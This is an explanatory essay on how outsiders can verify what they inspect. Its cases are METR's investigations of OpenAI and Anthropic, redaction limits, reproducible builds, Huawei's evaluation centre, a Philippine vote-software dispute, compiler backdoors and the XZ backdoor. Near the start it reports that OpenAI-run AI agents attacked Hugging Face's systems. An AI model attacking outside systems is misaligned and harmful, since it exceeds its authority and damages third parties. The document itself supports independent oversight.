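In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed three outsiders to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names them as Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. Reed (2026), in *METR Probes Six-Day Hugging Face Incident Investigation*, puts the total at six days.

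Greenblatt (2026) sets out the terms in a summary with the same title as the report. The investigators could study how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in connection with the attack. They could not study whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also set the period under study, 7 to 13 July. It has since said that related activity began in May and that its own infrastructure remained compromised after 13 July.

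OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and arranged conversations with its staff. But the investigators couldn't query the internal model behind most of the activity. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't test what the model would have done in slightly different circumstances.

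The investigators had so little time that they used OpenAI's models, including one that had played a small part in the incident, to analyse much of the material. OpenAI could also redact their report. OpenAI then published its own report, which drew on theirs, but the investigators hadn't endorsed its account. They didn't see it in advance, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

Greenblatt calls OpenAI's cooperation "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. Critics replied that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and that no other industry would call a report independent if its subject could redact it and refuse access next time. The inquiry was clearly better than having only OpenAI's account. But the excluded questions were the ones most likely to embarrass OpenAI, because they concerned the company's own conduct rather than that of its agents.

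Within those limits, the investigators could share much of their evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that they published their methods, though not their prompts or code. Cotra tells careful readers of the report that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". The agreed scope still limits what they can learn, but within it they don't have to take the investigators' interpretation on trust.

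### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR spent much longer on its inquiry at Anthropic, about 140 working days of staff time compared with at most 18 at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

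Their access improved during the inquiry. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analyses under this arrangement. Anthropic did keep the right to make redactions.

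METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

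The terms allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR notes that some of the redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

Anthropic also narrowed the questions partway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic wasn't responding to a bad verdict. But Anthropic presumably already had a good idea of the answer, and readers can't tell whether that influenced its decision.

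| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | agents' conduct in one incident | how much AI speeds up research |
| Time | six days | eleven weeks |
| Staff | three people | about two and a half full-time equivalents |
| Main material | about 1,300 transcripts | internal data and about fifteen interviews |
| Notable gap | no access to the main model | no check of how the company divides its compute |
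| Owner's power over the report | redaction | redaction |
| Evidence the public received | much of it, within a narrow scope | less than half of the most informative evidence |

METR saw more at Anthropic but could tell the public less of it, probably because deeper access brings an inspector closer to the information a company most wants to keep from competitors. Transcripts of a past incident may be embarrassing, but they are less useful to a rival than data on which research methods work best.

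### How much readers have to take on trust

The figures METR published leave a lot of room for disagreement. METR's main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores, is that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

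When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A reader with only the public numbers could reasonably argue for either a small acceleration or a very large one.

METR settled on a factor of about two, partly because of evidence that readers can't see, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Its possible biases therefore matter more than they would if readers could check the evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed one possible source of bias. A team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down its offer, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

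Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Some outside experts might have reached a different conclusion if they had seen the evidence.

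In September, before METR's report on Anthropic came out, Cotra argued for publishing evidence. Outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but Cotra thinks they should, as far as possible, be able to judge difficult scientific questions for themselves. In terms of the six premises, publishing the evidence makes readers rely less on the inspector's competence, though they still have to trust the inspector's honesty.

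Cotra adds that published evidence helps outsiders tell good evaluators from lenient ones, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient one. It also lets companies learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share privately. Cotra accepts that trade secrets make some redactions unavoidable.

Anthropic says it withholds some information from the public because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. The company describes METR's access as a substitute for publication, since evaluators can examine the private information and share evidence and conclusions about the risks. It said the redactions in the November report were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

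This reason is better than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets. If AI development is already dangerously fast, publishing details of what makes it fast could add to the danger. Cotra's point about companies learning from one another is much stronger for safety methods than for methods of making models more capable. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell from the redacted report which motive explains a particular cut.

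An inspector who has seen the private material can sometimes correct a misleading public statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one such case. In August Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a speed-up of more than two was plausible.

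In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but it made the estimate sound further from two, and more certain, than it was.

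METR was free to publish this disagreement, but it notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It takes no money from the companies it evaluates, but it can't do inspections like these unless they let it in. An owner who controls access can therefore put pressure on an inspector even without the right to redact.

### Staff who speak to inspectors

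Inspectors also depend on what an owner's staff are willing to tell them. In New Jersey, the defendants learned of an important adjustment in the breath-test software only when one of its programmers testified. If staff are afraid to speak openly, an inspector may never hear of a problem, and the report will have no redaction to show readers that something is missing.

Suppose the imaginary lender fires a programmer who told the inspector about the exception for one customer number. The lender says the programmer broke its confidentiality rules, and the programmer says the lender wanted to hide the exception.

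Outsiders can't judge which account is right without seeing what the programmer disclosed. Both may be partly true, since someone who is allowed to answer an inspector's questions can still disclose more than the owner agreed to. But even if the lender's account is entirely correct, other employees may well become more cautious with inspectors, because they may not know how much they may disclose. An owner could reduce this problem by giving staff written rules on what they may tell an inspector and letting the inspector publish them.

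### Partial remedies

The easiest remedy is to publish the terms of an inspection, preferably before it starts. They should include the dates, the questions, any subjects the owner has excluded, and the owner's powers over the report. The owner can hardly claim that these are trade secrets. If the terms are public from the start, people will notice if the owner withholds an unfavourable report. But publishing the terms leaves the excluded questions unanswered. Readers of the OpenAI report know that the investigators couldn't assess the company's safeguards, but they still can't tell whether those safeguards worked.

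An inspector can also list what the owner withheld and say how much it mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. In November, METR's evaluators reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evaluators' best evidence. Even if the redactions in the two reports are equally large, these statements give readers good reason to be more cautious about the November report.

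The inspector can also judge the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and assessed, among other things, the general scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. Readers still have to trust METR's assessment, but they no longer have to rely on Anthropic alone to say that the redactions were justified.

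The most ambitious of these remedies is to give the full version to a public body that will keep it secret. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted November report. Anthropic declined, saying that public disclosure of the redacted material could speed up other AI developers. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Byrne's letter to the company of 4 December, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

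Byrne accepts that there is a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argues that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. That is a good answer to the reason Anthropic gave, though the company might still worry about leaks or about having to give the same material to other governments.

Congress could subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested. Mowshowitz supports the idea. He would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. A committee of politicians may not be able to interpret the evidence, though, and would probably need its own expert. A regulator with technical staff and a legal duty of secrecy would be better placed to read the full report, compare it with reports on other companies, and tell the public whether the redactions hid anything that would change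 the report's conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of access could also criticise the owner without risking its next inspection.

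## Whether the deployed program was built from the inspected code

An honest, competent inspector can read every line of a program's source code, publish a full report, and still have examined the wrong program. Computers run binaries, and the inspector may have only the owner's word that the installed binary was built from the inspected source code. If the imaginary lender shows the inspector a program with a threshold of €1,500 but installs one with a threshold of €2,000, the report will accurately describe a program that the lender doesn't use.

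The inspector can build the source code and compare the result with the binary on the lender's computers. The two often don't match even when everyone is honest, because building the same source code twice can produce different files.

### Why two honest builds can differ

Say the lender's program has two source files, one with the income rule and one that writes the refusal letter. The lender's engineer builds it on Monday, and the inspector builds it on Tuesday.

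The build starts by gathering the source files and the libraries, which are ready-made code from other programmers. If the inspector's computer fetches a newer version of a library than the engineer used, the inspector will build a slightly different program.

The compiler then translates each source file into machine instructions, and there are many correct ways to do this. To double a number, one version of a compiler may multiply it by two and the next may add it to itself. Many builds also record the date and the name of the folder they ran in, so the engineer's file and the inspector's will contain different dates and folder names.

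Next, a program called a linker joins the translated pieces into one file. If it takes them in whatever order the computer lists them, the income rule may come first in one build and the refusal letter in the other. Finally, the lender may add a digital signature to prove that the file came from the lender. The inspector can't produce that signature, so it has to be removed before the files are compared.

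Developers can eliminate most of these differences. They can replace the build date with the date of the last change to the source code, sort the files by name, and record the exact version of every tool and library. If they eliminate every difference, the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who builds the same source code with the recorded tools will get the same binary, bit for bit.

### What a matching hash proves

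Binaries are too long to compare by eye, so people compare hashes. A toy hash, simple enough to calculate by hand, shows how the comparison works. Suppose the lender's binary is six digits, made up of the day of the month it was built and the income threshold. To compute the hash, take the first digit, multiply it by 31 and add the next digit, then repeat with the result until the digits run out. Whenever the result reaches 9,973, divide it by 9,973 and keep the remainder.

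| Build | Binary | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| On the 28th, threshold €1,500 | 281500 | 6161 |
| On the 29th, threshold €1,500 | 291500 | 2193 |
| On the 28th, threshold €1,400 | 281400 | 5200 |

Suppose the inspector's build has the hash 6161. In this example, a file on the lender's computer with the hash 2193 differs from the build only in a harmless date, while a file with the hash 5200 means the lender is using a different rule. The inspector can't tell from the hashes which case applies. A mismatch proves that the files differ, but someone has to open them and account for every difference before accusing anyone of fraud.

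A match in the toy system proves little, because a million six-digit files share only 9,973 hashes, about 100 files per hash. A cheat could search for a rigged file with the right hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody has found two files that share one. If the inspector's build and the installed file have the same SHA-256 hash, the inspected source code produces the installed file.

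The inspector also needs the installed file's hash. If the installed program reports its own hash, a program built from different code can report the hash of the inspected version. It is safer to copy the file from the machine's storage and compute the hash on another computer.

### Huawei's evaluation centre

British inspectors tried for a decade to check whether the software deployed in telecom equipment was built from the source code they had inspected. Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied much of the equipment in Britain's phone and broadband networks, and the government wanted to manage the risk to national security. In November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the company's products and source code.

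Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the government had considerable control over it. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products were relevant and approved the programme of work. Permanent staff, who numbered 38 at the end of 2018, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 an oversight board supervised Huawei's centre. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

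Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year and found no major concerns. The audits didn't cover the competence of the staff or the quality of their tests. In the audit for 2019, Ernst & Young found that Huawei had received three reports, all about low-impact problems, before the government or the phone companies did, which was against the rules.

The centre first tried to match its source code to the installed binaries in 2011 and failed. Huawei's staff in China had been sending it only the code extracted for the features that British phone companies had bought. In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board still thought the matching work was promising. That December Huawei promised to deliver the full code, and did so during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the inspectors had spent years examining incomplete source code.

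Having Huawei's full code didn't let inspectors confirm that the programs in use were built from it. Huawei's own engineers investigated and found that the company's build process wasn't repeatable. In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei and HCSEC had worked on four products and could rebuild one of them to match the version on sale. The board said it could offer "only limited assurance" until inspectors could trace the code they examined to the programs in use. It expected the work on all products to finish by mid-2020.

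The next year's findings, in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), were worse. No British phone company could use the one matching version, because it depended on versions of other software that their networks didn't have. The centre had not finished checking the other three products. It had also found out why the builds were so hard to repeat:

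- Huawei's build computers weren't clean at the start, and many contained source code left over from earlier builds.
- Some compilers gave different results from the same input, or changed how they optimised the code according to settings on the computer.
- Components with apparently identical version numbers contained significant differences.

The centre had described many of these faults in a 2016 report, which Huawei rejected at the time. By 2019 the board doubted there was any point in continuing to match binaries product by product, and the centre and the government's experts agreed that Huawei should redesign its build process from scratch.

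The board gave two main reasons for insisting that the deployed program match the inspected code. Without a match, nobody could be confident that the centre had examined the code running in British networks. It would also be hard to tell whether Huawei had repaired a known fault in every version of a product. This second reason applies even if Huawei was entirely honest. The board reported that the government's experts attributed the defects they found to poor engineering and did not think Chinese state interference had caused them.

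The standard was also looser than that of a reproducible build. The board wanted a binary "equivalent to (not necessarily identical to)" Huawei's, with differences that were easy to explain. It warned that a match does not assure quality or security. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies, and a perfect match would have proved only that the installed equipment contained them.

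### Whether the standard was fair

The board wrote that a modern engineering process would normally link source code to binaries "as a side effect". Gilmore (2020), in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, objected that it was unfair to apply this theory only to Huawei. John Gilmore is a programmer who co-founded Cygnus Support, which achieved reproducible builds of its programming tools in the 1990s. He argued that makers of operating systems and the software inside devices had seldom done the same, and that even the volunteers working on reproducible builds for the major free operating systems had not fully succeeded with any of them.

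Gilmore was probably right about the industry, so the failed matches aren't good evidence that Huawei was worse than its competitors. Nobody had published a comparable examination of their builds. But the centre's job was to tell the British government about Huawei's equipment, and it couldn't do this reliably without knowing which code the equipment ran, whether or not other companies met the same standard.

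Gilmore also suspected that British intelligence was keeping the vulnerabilities to itself, and wasn't sure whether anyone had told Huawei. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), however, the centre had since 2012 sent its findings to the government, the affected phone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. It could delay giving Huawei the full details in rare cases of national significance, and did so during 2019.

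### What followed

The comparison then began to work, and by the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight product builds. This gave the board some confidence that the centre had inspected those specific products. But Huawei was still doing the matching as a special project for Britain rather than as a routine result of its build process, so the government's experts doubted that the matching would last.

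The four phone companies using Huawei's 5G base station had five versions of it between them, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said all five came from a single global product line, but the board had seen no evidence of this, so it couldn't rely on inspections in other countries.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) again reported eight matching builds, in line with expectations, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. By then American sanctions had made it hard for the centre to buy equipment and tools, so Huawei had transferred the centre to a new company, which Huawei also indirectly owned.

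In July 2020 the government announced that Huawei would have to leave Britain's 5G networks, and in October 2022 it sent legal orders to 35 network operators. They must remove the company's equipment from those networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). The government banned Huawei mainly because American sanctions had forced the company to change its suppliers, which made its products much harder to assess. The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* also cites the board's criticisms of Huawei's engineering and the Chinese state's power over the company. The failure to match binaries contributed to the case against Huawei but did not cause the ban.

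The centre still has a role because, since April 2023, operators have needed an evaluation, normally from the centre, of any Huawei equipment they are still allowed to use. But the public could no longer follow its work. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reports that the board's annual report had not appeared since 2021, and cites a claim that the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, had shelved it.

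In August 2026 the government proposed similar powers over suppliers to energy, water, transport, health and other sectors. Martin (2026) writes in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that ministers could use the powers without publicly naming the supplier or sending it a copy of the order. A supplier that had not received the order could hardly use an inspection to answer the government's concerns.

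### Two version numbers in the Philippines

The Philippines used new vote-counting machines from the Korean company Miru Systems in its elections on 12 May 2025. Two days before the vote, Harold Respicio, a lawyer running for vice mayor of a town in Isabela province, posted on Facebook that the machines would run version 3.5.0 of the software, although the certified version was 3.4.0. CoverStory's *Kontra Daya flags the automated election system used on Election Day* reports that the Computer Professionals' Union noted the versions' different hashes, which began with 3AD9 for 3.4.0 and 0438 for 3.5.0. The union warned that the new version could contain a backdoor for manipulating the results.

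Four characters are enough to prove that the hashes came from different files, but the only change might have been the version number stored in the program. Before the election, George Garcia, the chairman of the Commission on Elections, gave another explanation, saying that Respicio had seen the hash from the source code review, whereas the final version was the "trusted build", the official build that the commission installs on the machines. A hash of source code and a hash of the binary made from it would differ even if nobody had changed anything.

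The official explanations are hard to reconcile. The commission first called Respicio's allegation fake news and said that version 3.4.0 had become 3.5.0 after certification. VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2025) likewise said that the machines used the exact code that had passed the audit, under a new version number. But according to GMA News' *Comelec*, Pro V&V, the American company that certified the software, told the commission that its own review report of 30 April was out of date and left out changes that Miru had submitted on 28 March. Pro V&V said it had reviewed version 3.5 and used that version for the final build.

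Pro V&V's account is plausible, because people sometimes send old versions of documents by mistake. But Pro V&V said it had finished reviewing the final build by 9 a.m. Philippine time on 29 March, at most 33 hours after Miru submitted the changes. Whether that was enough time depends on how large the changes were. Pro V&V promised a revised report that would differ only in the file name, version number and hash. The revised report would confirm which version Pro V&V had reviewed, but voters wouldn't learn from it what Miru had changed.

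A group of religious leaders, former officials and civil society organisations later filed a complaint with the National Bureau of Investigation. They accused Garcia and others of interfering with the software and listed 110,000 counts, one for each machine. In GMA News' *Garcia*, the chairman replies that the commission used only version 3.5.0, that this version went through source code review, and that the commission deposited a copy at the central bank. He also says observers from the PPCRV, a Catholic poll-watching group, saw that the final build was version 3.5.0.

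The observers' account is good evidence of which version the commission built, but it doesn't show that anyone had reviewed the changes, because people watching a build can't see what is in the code. In its *Preliminary Statement* (2025), the EU Election Observation Mission welcomed the invitation to outside observers but noted that the final certification report had missed its legal deadline and appeared only shortly before election day, and that the test results weren't public.

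Garcia considered the election results the best evidence. The PPCRV had found that 99.909% of the results sent from polling places matched those on the servers, and a manual audit of randomly chosen precincts had found the machines 99.9972% accurate. Of the two checks, only the manual audit can test the allegation, because people counted the paper ballots themselves. The PPCRV's comparison would miss a machine that miscounted votes, since it would send the same wrong total to every server.

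The audit covered 762 groups of precincts. If the machines had cheated in a random 1% of all groups, the chance that the audit included at least one of them is

1 − 0.99⁷⁶² ≈ 0.9995.

The audit is therefore strong evidence against widespread fraud in the national count. But if machine fraud had affected only 0.1% of the groups, the audit would have had about a 53% chance of detecting it, so it could easily have missed fraud in a single town like the one where Respicio was running.

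The critics established that the published review named a different version from the one in the machines, but not that anyone had substituted a rigged program. The commission has good evidence that the national count was accurate and much weaker evidence that the certifier properly reviewed the last changes. An independent expert could settle most of the dispute by comparing the source code of the two versions and listing every line that differs.

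The Philippine Supreme Court has since rejected a petition, led by two bishops, for manual counting in every precinct, according to Manila Bulletin's *Manual counting of votes not needed in automated local, national elections* (2026). The court held that the election law doesn't require manual counting and that the paper receipts machines print for voters are a built-in safeguard. The EU observers had given the receipts less weight because the commission had no procedure for using them to verify results. The ruling, which became public in May 2026, didn't decide which version Pro V&V had reviewed. In April, the court had also asked the commission to respond to two groups that wanted to join a case against automated counting in the 2025 election, according to *SC tells Comelec, DFA to answer petition vs vote-count automation* (2026).

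### Letting several people repeat the build

A reproducible build would have made both disputes much easier to resolve, because anyone with the source code and the tools could have checked whether the program matched the code. Open-source projects have made the most progress. By 2025, tests could reproduce well over 90% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system. Fedora, another version of Linux, had reached about 90% and was aiming for 99%. For *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale? Yes* (2025), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt more than 700,000 packages from the Nix collection, dating from 2017 to 2023. The share that matched bit for bit ranged from 69% to 91% and generally rose over time.

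If 97% of packages are reproducible, a device that uses 200 packages will have about six that don't match. An inspector still has to explain the differences in those six, because a saboteur needs to tamper with only one, but that is far easier than explaining differences in all 200.

An owner can make its builds reproducible without publishing its source code. If a governing party and an opposition trust different computer scientists, each party's expert could build the vote-counting program under a duty of secrecy and announce its hash. If both hashes match the file on the machines, a voter who trusts either expert has good reason to believe the machines run the inspected program. If one expert lied about the hash, the other could expose the lie.

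AI models are harder to reproduce because their weights come from training. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Chips that do many additions at once don't always finish them in the same order, and the differences can grow during training. Two training runs with the same code and data may therefore end with different weights, even if nobody tampered with either one. Repeating the training of a large model would also be very expensive. For most purposes, the inspector can instead record the hash of the weights they tested and compare it with the hash of the deployed file. If the hashes match, the weights are the same, but this doesn't show that they came from the code and data the owner showed the inspector.

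### An inspector who compiles the program

If the inspector builds the program and delivers the binary to users, the builds don't have to be reproducible. TikTok proposed this for its American app. The US government feared that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, could use the app for spying or propaganda. Under a plan called Project Texas, the American software company Oracle would inspect TikTok's source code, compile the app and deliver it to the app stores. ByteDance's engineers would have had no opportunity to replace the inspected version before it reached users.

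The plan didn't satisfy the US government, and in 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to give up control of the American app or face a ban. A joint venture took over in January 2026. Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX, each own 15%, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. According to the venture's announcement, Oracle is its "trusted security partner" and continually helps it review and validate source code. The venture also said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud.

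Oracle is therefore inspecting a company that it partly owns and that pays it for computing. A security scandal would cost Oracle money too, so it has a reason to inspect carefully, but it has less reason than an outsider to publicise a fault that could drive users away. If an inspector compiles the program, users who distrust the inspector are protected only if somebody else can repeat the build. Compiling the app reveals little about what the retrained algorithm recommends, because that depends on the algorithm's weights.

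In a witnessed build, the owner compiles the program in front of witnesses, who can check which source code goes in, record the hash of the resulting binary, and later compare it with the hash of the file on each machine. This works even if nobody can reproduce the binary afterwards, and it takes much less work than redesigning the build process. But witnesses can't see what the computer does with the commands an engineer types. People who weren't in the room also have to trust those who were, as the dispute in the Philippines showed.

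### A dishonest compiler

All these remedies rely on the compiler. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could sabotage a program without leaving any trace in source code.

In the imaginary lender's case, a saboteur first changes the compiler so that it recognises the lender's program and secretly adds the exception for one customer number. An inspector who read only the lender's source code would find nothing, but one who also read the compiler's source code would find the trick. People usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one, so the saboteur adds a second trick, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both tricks into the new binary. After compiling this once, the saboteur can delete both tricks from the source code. From then on, anyone who uses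 the tampered binary to compile the clean source code will get another tampered compiler.

Reproducible builds can't reveal a tampered compiler if every inspector uses it, because the inspectors will all get the same sabotaged binary and their hashes will match. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they didn't create themselves.

David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, worked out a reply in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). Suppose an inspector suspects compiler A and has its source code, along with an unrelated compiler, B. The inspector proceeds as follows:

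1. Use B to compile A's source code. The result behaves as A's source code says it should, but its machine instructions differ from those in A's binary because B translated them.
2. Use that result to compile A's source code again.
3. Compare the new binary with the original binary of A.

An honest A and the compiler from step 1 both follow A's source code, so they should translate the same input in the same way. If A originally compiled itself and its builds are reproducible, the binary from step 2 should therefore match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's trick, the binaries will differ, unless B contains a matching trick. B can be old, slow and full of bugs, as long as it compiles A's source code correctly.

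Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. The method exposed the corrupted one. An early attempt with another small compiler, tcc, failed to produce a match for a reason unrelated to tampering. The compiler reserved twelve bytes for certain numbers that needed only ten, and filled the other two with whatever was in memory.

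Wheeler's method makes Thompson's attack much harder, because the attacker would have to tamper with every compiler that an inspector might choose as B. But a match shows only that A's binary corresponds to A's source. Somebody still has to read that source, and the processor running the compilers could be compromised.

### When the released source isn't the public source

Inspectors also need to know which source code went into the build. Most versions of Linux include XZ Utils, a set of programs for compressing files. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a computer remotely took about half a second longer than it should have. He traced the delay to a backdoor in the latest releases of XZ Utils. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers.

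The project kept its source code in a public repository, but many Linux distributors built the program from a separate release package. That package contained a build script that wasn't in the repository, and the script activated malicious code hidden among the test files. Someone who read only the repository would have missed the script, even though the package was also public. A reproducible build from the package would have matched the installed program, because both would have contained the backdoor.

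A comparison of the package with the repository would have revealed the extra script. But release packages often contain files that developers generate automatically and don't keep in the repository, so a difference would not have seemed suspicious in itself. Huawei's messy builds carried a similar risk, because a malicious difference is much easier to overlook when legitimate builds differ in hundreds of ways.

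An inspector of a secret program can reduce this risk by recording the hash of the source package before reading it, building from exactly that package, and asking the owner to explain any file in it that isn't in the owner's repository.

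## Whether the program stays the same and behaves in use as it did under examination

An inspector's confirmation that an installed program came from the inspected source code applies to the day of the check. If the owner says a year later that the program "hasn't changed", they may mean that the file is the same, that its settings and data are the same too, or that the program still behaves the same way. A matching hash proves only that the file is the same.

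Suppose the imaginary lender's program reads its income threshold from a separate settings file, and an employee raises the threshold from €1,500 to €2,000. The binary's hash still matches the inspector's, but the lender now refuses people who earn €1,800. Vote-counting programs also depend on separate data. Before each election, officials prepare a file that matches each ballot position to a candidate. If someone swaps two entries, a certified program will give each of those candidates the other's votes.

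An inspector can hash the settings and data too, but the program may still act differently later because its behaviour can depend on circumstances such as the date. If one line of the lender's program raises the threshold to €2,000 after 1 January, an inspector who tests it in December will see nothing wrong. In January the lender will refuse different people, even though every file is unchanged.

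### A DNA program that changed after its approval

New York City's FST, the DNA program that left some data out of its calculations without notifying the user, had passed a long validation study. The study couldn't have revealed the omission because the medical examiner's laboratory added the function that caused it afterwards.

The state's Commission on Forensic Science approved FST in December 2010, and the laboratory began using it in criminal cases on 7 April 2011. The next day, staff learned that it had produced a negative likelihood ratio, which is impossible because the ratio is one probability divided by another. The Brooklyn judge Danny Chun (2023) writes in *People v Burrus* that a programmer making unrelated changes, some of them cosmetic, had accidentally deleted a couple of words from a line of code. (He is not the Chun in New Jersey's breath-test case.)

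The laboratory took FST offline, restored the earlier code and added a safeguard. FST calculated a likelihood ratio for each of 15 places on the genome, called loci, and multiplied the results. With the safeguard, FST left a locus out of the calculation if the DNA variants found there together made up at least 97% of all variants at that locus in any of four reference populations. The laboratory resumed casework with the altered program in June or July 2011.

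This could change how strong the evidence appears. Suppose 14 loci give a combined ratio of 50, and the fifteenth gives 0.1 because the suspect's variants are missing there. The product is 5, which the laboratory would have called "limited support" for the claim that the suspect had contributed to the sample. If FST ignored the fifteenth locus, the ratio would be 50, or "moderate support". Ignoring a locus where the suspect matched would instead make the evidence look weaker.

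Defence lawyers had reason to suspect a discrepancy before they saw any code. Richard Torres, a lawyer at New York's Legal Aid Society, which was in dispute with the laboratory, writes that a colleague built a program meant to do the same calculations as FST. Its answers often matched FST's but sometimes didn't, and the lawyers couldn't tell which program was wrong. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to show FST's code to the defence in a gun case. Nathaniel Adams, who later advised Corey Pickett's lawyers in New Jersey, read the code and found the function. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that the laboratory had by then used FST in about 1,350 cases.

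In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues measured the effect by running FST with the function on and off. The function dropped at least one locus in 104 of the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study. They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, making 28,000 comparisons. With the function on, FST wrongly implicated someone in five comparisons where it otherwise wouldn't have, and it corrected about as many errors. There were 23 false positives either way. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function made the results less accurate overall, but they found no sign that anyone had meant to disadvantage defendants.

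Eugene Lien, an assistant director at the laboratory, said in a 2017 affidavit that the change had not affected FST's methodology, so the laboratory did not have to submit it to the commission. Two scientists who testified for the prosecution in the Brooklyn case pointed out that comments in the code clearly explained the function. In their view, the function didn't consistently favour the prosecution. When defence lawyers complained to the state in 2017, a scientific subcommittee found no merit in the complaint but didn't decide whether the change was material.

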